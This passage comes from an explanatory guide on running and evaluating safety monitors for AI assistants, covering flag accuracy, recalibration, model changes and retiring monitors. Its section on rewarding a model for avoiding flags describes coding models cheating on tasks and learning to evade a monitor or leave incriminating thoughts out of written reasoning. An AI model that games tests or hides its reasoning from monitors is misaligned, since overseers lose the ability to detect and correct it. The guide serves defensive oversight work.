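| Flags | 20,880 | 20,440 | 20,430 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 100 | 50 | 550 |

Flags alone can't distinguish the success from the failure, so the deployer also needs its random audits of unflagged conversations.

Even when positive predictive value falls for a good reason, the deployer may have to change its response. A warning is justified when the chance of harm is at least about 2%, so warning every flagged user stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 440 conversations a month are harmful. The deployer could then warn only users with higher scores. It would also have to recalibrate the scores. If the number of harmful conversations halves at every score, the odds of harm halve too, so a score that used to mean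 a 50% chance of harm now means 33%.

Successful responses can also make the labels wrong. If the assistant interrupts a fraud and the victim keeps her money, a record of outcomes will show no harm, and the flag will look false. A monitor retrained on those records would learn to treat such conversations as safe. Reviewers should therefore label what the user was trying to do separately from what happened. Where it is ethical, the deployer can also log a small random sample of flags without acting on them, to see what happens in those cases.

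### New users and new models

The monitor's error rates can drift even if the deployer doesn't change the monitor. A launch in another country brings new languages, and a popular new game may prompt many harmless messages about violence. A vendor may also update the model behind the monitor without telling the deployer.

Replacing the assistant's model can be more disruptive, because the monitor may have learned to recognise the old model's habits. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and a new model's reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI has published data and code for testing how well monitors can detect problems from this reasoning, and has added results for several earlier models to those models' safety reports. This makes it easier to see whether a new model is harder to monitor, although some of the tests use private data that outsiders can't get.

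Before switching to a new model, the deployer can have it answer a sample of past requests, then ask reviewers to label the answers and compare their labels with the monitor's flags. The deployer should also keep a fixed test set to detect changes in the monitor, and take fresh samples of live traffic to detect changes in users, which the fixed set can't show. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to find weaknesses.

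### Rewarding a model for avoiding flags

A developer can make a monitor less useful by training the model to avoid its flags. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Suppose a coding model cheats in 1,000 attempts, and the monitor flags 900 of them. If each flag lowers the attempt's score, training discourages the kinds of cheating that the monitor detects. The other 100 attempts still get full marks, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A drop in flags could therefore mean that the model has become honest or that it has become better at hiding its cheating.

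Training a model on a monitor's results is most dangerous when the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, because the model can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI says its policy is not to use monitor results to score individual training examples. The company also aims not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident in some training runs. Nobody knows how much of this training a model can undergo before its reasoning becomes misleading.

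The policy has a drawback, since flags are an obvious source of examples for correcting known faults. Developers can still use flags to find the causes of faults. If flags show that a model cheats mostly on tasks with a broken test, the developer can repair the test. The developer can also write new examples of good behaviour, then check the result with human reviewers and a monitor that was not used in the work.

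Even then, a developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags may have picked the one that best evades the monitor. Keeping one monitor out of all such choices provides a check that the selection hasn't distorted.

### When to recalibrate or retire a monitor

Each month, a deployer could track:

| Measure | Source | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Reports from victims, support staff and police | It doesn't fall after a new response |
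| Harm in all traffic | Random audits | It rises while flags stay level |
| Sensitivity | Reviews of unflagged conversations | It drops by more than chance would explain |
| Positive predictive value by score | Random samples of flags | It falls below the cut-off for the action |
| Effect of the response | Comparison with silent flags | The two groups have similar outcomes |
| Burden on users | Warnings per user, days of restriction, successful appeals | It grows faster than the harm prevented |

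If the monitor still ranks conversations well but its predicted rates no longer match the observed ones, recalibration is enough. If harmful and harmless conversations have started to get similar scores, recalibration won't help, and the monitor needs new training data or a replacement.

The deployer should withdraw a response to flags if a large enough trial rules out a worthwhile benefit, even if the flags are accurate. The monitor may still be useful for estimating how common the problem is. The deployer should retire the monitor once it no longer improves any decision, for example because a newer one catches the same cases with fewer false flags.

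A low number of harmful cases isn't enough reason to retire a monitor, because acting on its flags may be what keeps the number low. The deployer can first stop acting on flags for a small random group of users while the monitor keeps recording them. If harm doesn't rise in that group over a period long enough to detect a rise, the deployer can extend the pause to everyone and then switch the monitor off. For harms too rare or too serious to test this way, the deployer should keep the old monitor running until a replacement has caught the same known cases.
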